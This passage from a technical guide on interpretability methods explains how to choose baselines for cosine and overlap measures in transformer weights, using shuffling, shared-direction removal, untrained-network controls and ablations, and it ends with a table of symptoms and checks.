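A measure can stay the same under every relevant transformation and still be misleading because its baseline is wrong. Suppose a layer has 3,072 ungated neurons and a residual stream of width 768, and the mean cosine between a neuron's reading and writing vectors is +0.05. For random directions, each cosine has a standard deviation of 0.036, so the mean of 3,072 independent cosines has a standard error of 0.00065. The observed mean is therefore about 77 standard errors above zero.

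It would be natural to conclude that the neurons tend to reinforce what they read. But suppose also that every reading vector and every writing vector has a cosine of 0.25 with one shared direction. Any reading vector then has an expected cosine of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 with any writing vector, even one from a different neuron. Shuffling the pairs reveals this:

| Comparison | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
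| Each neuron's own vectors | +0.0500 |
| Shuffled pairs | +0.0625 |
| Effect of the pairing | −0.0125 |

The effect of the pairing is about 19 standard errors below zero. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the calculation is an exact identity:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \cdot w_i \;=\; \bar r \cdot \bar w \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\cdot(w_i - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar w$ are the average reading and writing vectors. The term $\bar r \cdot \bar w$ is the average dot product over all possible pairs, so one can compute the mean for shuffled pairs without shuffling.

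The positive mean shows that when a typical neuron is active, it adds a little of the direction it reads, and so reinforces its own input. The negative pairing effect shows that it reinforces its own input less than it reinforces the average neuron's input. The data therefore support the claim that this layer amplifies a direction that all its neurons read, but not the claim that each neuron amplifies its own feature.

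The 77 standard errors rule out only the hypothesis that the vectors point in independent random directions, which may not have been the right hypothesis to test.

#### Shuffling gated neurons

Shuffling is less reliable for gated neurons because the shuffled baseline depends on the choice of coordinates. We can reverse the signs of a neuron's linear input and writing vectors together without changing its output. If we do this to half the neurons in the example, the mean cosine stays at +0.05, but the shared components now cancel in $\bar r$ and $\bar w$. The shuffled mean therefore falls to about zero, and the apparent pairing effect becomes +0.05.

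One solution is to remove the shared direction instead of shuffling. If m is a unit vector along that direction, each neuron's dot product splits into two parts:

$$r \cdot w = (r \cdot m)(w \cdot m) + r_\perp \cdot w_\perp$$

where $r_\perp$ and $w_\perp$ are what remains after removing the components along m. Reversing both signs doesn't change either part. In the example, the parts average +0.0625 and −0.0125 whichever signs the model file uses. To find m, one can take the leading right singular vector of a matrix whose rows are all the reading and writing vectors, which doesn't depend on their signs either.

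Splitting the dot products this way would show how much the directions that many neurons in a layer share contribute to the positive median cosines Gerstner and Schütze found in early-middle layers.

#### How many shuffles, and what they miss

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test with B random draws can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 shuffles. Correcting for tests on 20 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0025, which takes at least 399 shuffles to reach.

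Shuffling tests only whether the pairing matters. It can't show that the inner product is appropriate, because the real and shuffled pairs use the same one. If the analyst searched for the best-matching pairs, the baseline has to come from the same search run on unrelated vectors.

### Repeat the measurement on untrained weights

If an untrained network with the same architecture shows the same correlation, training isn't needed to explain it.

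This check is most useful for measures with a baseline above zero. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, measured how much the subspaces that attention heads use for their queries overlap. If each subspace has k dimensions and $P_i$ is the projection onto the subspace of head i, the overlap of two heads is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|P_i P_j\|^2$$

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces in a stream of width d, it averages k/d.

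| Model | Expected for random subspaces | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 0.083 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 0.031 | 0.100 |

The overlap in the trained models exceeded the baseline in every layer, so training seems to increase it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few identical heads could produce the same average as many that overlap partially.

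Checking an untrained network also can't show that the measure is independent of the coordinates. Xiao and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions two subspaces share is the only comparison that stays the same under every invertible change of basis. Rotations leave the overlap unchanged, but other changes of basis can alter it. Invariance to rotation is enough for the residual stream if the gains are folded into the weights, but Xiao and colleagues describe the measure as requiring only the query weights, so they probably didn't fold them. The check wouldn't reveal this problem, because an untrained network's gains are normally all 1.

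A simulation can sometimes replace the untrained network as a baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues needed a baseline for the cosine between two matrices of the form $W^{\top}W$, treating each matrix as one long vector. They generated 1,000 pairs of random matrices and found an average cosine of 0.1427, which matched their theoretical result. They also used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The simpler baseline could have been too low for this version, so they ran a new simulation using the real activations.

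#### Which untrained weights?

Training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their directions, so the starting weights aren't always the best comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used several versions of the Pythia language models. One had the starting weights. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and a third was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings.

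SAEs trained on the activations of each version often scored similarly for the trained and random models on standard measures of SAE quality, including automated interpretability. The models with matched means and variances generally scored closer to the trained models than those with the original starting weights, so a difference between a network before and after training may partly reflect the size of its weights.

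Despite the similar scores, Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, while features in the random ones mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A measure that gives similar results for trained and untrained networks can't establish that a network has learned something, but a different measure still might.

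The check is weaker for cosines between reading and writing vectors, because standard initialisation draws the two vectors independently, so their average cosine should be close to zero. In the constructed example, the trained layer's +0.05 would differ clearly from the untrained layer's value, and the check would miss the problem that shuffling reveals. It is still worth running as a test of the code, since a mean cosine far from zero before training would suggest a mistake.

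### Compare the correlation with an ablation

The remaining question is whether the relationship between the weights affects what the network does. Removing a whole neuron doesn't answer this well, because most neurons also write in directions that they don't read. A more specific ablation removes only the part of the writing vector that lies along the reading vector:

$$w' = w - \frac{w \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

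The control removes a component of the same size in a random direction. If both removals have the same effect on the loss, the correlation has no special importance for the model's predictions. With a cosine of 0.05, the component is only 5% of the writing vector's length, so one would probably have to change the whole layer at once to see an effect on the loss.

This ablation would test the cosine-dependent part of Gerstner and Schütze's hypothesis about conditional enrichment neurons. The effectiveness and helpfulness scores for virtual weights are based on the same idea.

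An ablation can fail to show a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one changes little. Removing neurons in groups reduces this risk.

Changing a model's behaviour by ablating or otherwise editing a feature is also not enough to show that training found a meaningful direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values and trained the rest. In another version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On a test that used features to edit specific facts, these baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

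Korznikov and colleagues introduced the 0.8 version because they noticed that decoder vectors stay close to their starting values during training. This tendency makes a shared random seed a more plausible explanation for the high decoder cosines McCann found.

The result of an ablation depends on the coordinates if the removed unit does. Kim proved that deleting one column of a LoRA factor and the matching row of the other can have an arbitrarily large effect, depending on the basis used to write the same update. An ablation should therefore remove a unit that doesn't depend on the choice of basis, such as a neuron, a whole attention head or a direction in the residual stream.

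### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the gains reverses the sign of a cosine | The stored vectors use different coordinates | Fold and centre before comparing |
| The score changes but the outputs don't | The score depends on the coordinates | Use an invariant score, or fix the coordinates and report them |
| Cosine and Pearson correlation disagree | The vectors have large mean coordinates | Find out whether the network uses the mean |
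| One or two coordinates produce most of the cosine | Outlying coordinates | Remove them and recompute |
| Shuffled pairs score as high as real ones | A direction that all the vectors share | Remove the shared direction and recompute |
| Nearly every vector has a good match in another network | A search over many candidates | Repeat the search on unrelated vectors |
| Whitened token vectors are nearly orthogonal | The whitening itself | Repeat with untrained or shuffled unembeddings |
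| Untrained weights give the same result | The architecture or the input data | Look for a measure that separates trained from untrained networks |
| Two SAEs have almost the same decoder vectors | A shared random seed | Compare the vectors with their starting values, then retrain with new seeds |
| The correlation is strong but the ablation has no effect | Other pathways compensate, or the connection doesn't matter | Remove groups of units, with random removals of the same size as a control |
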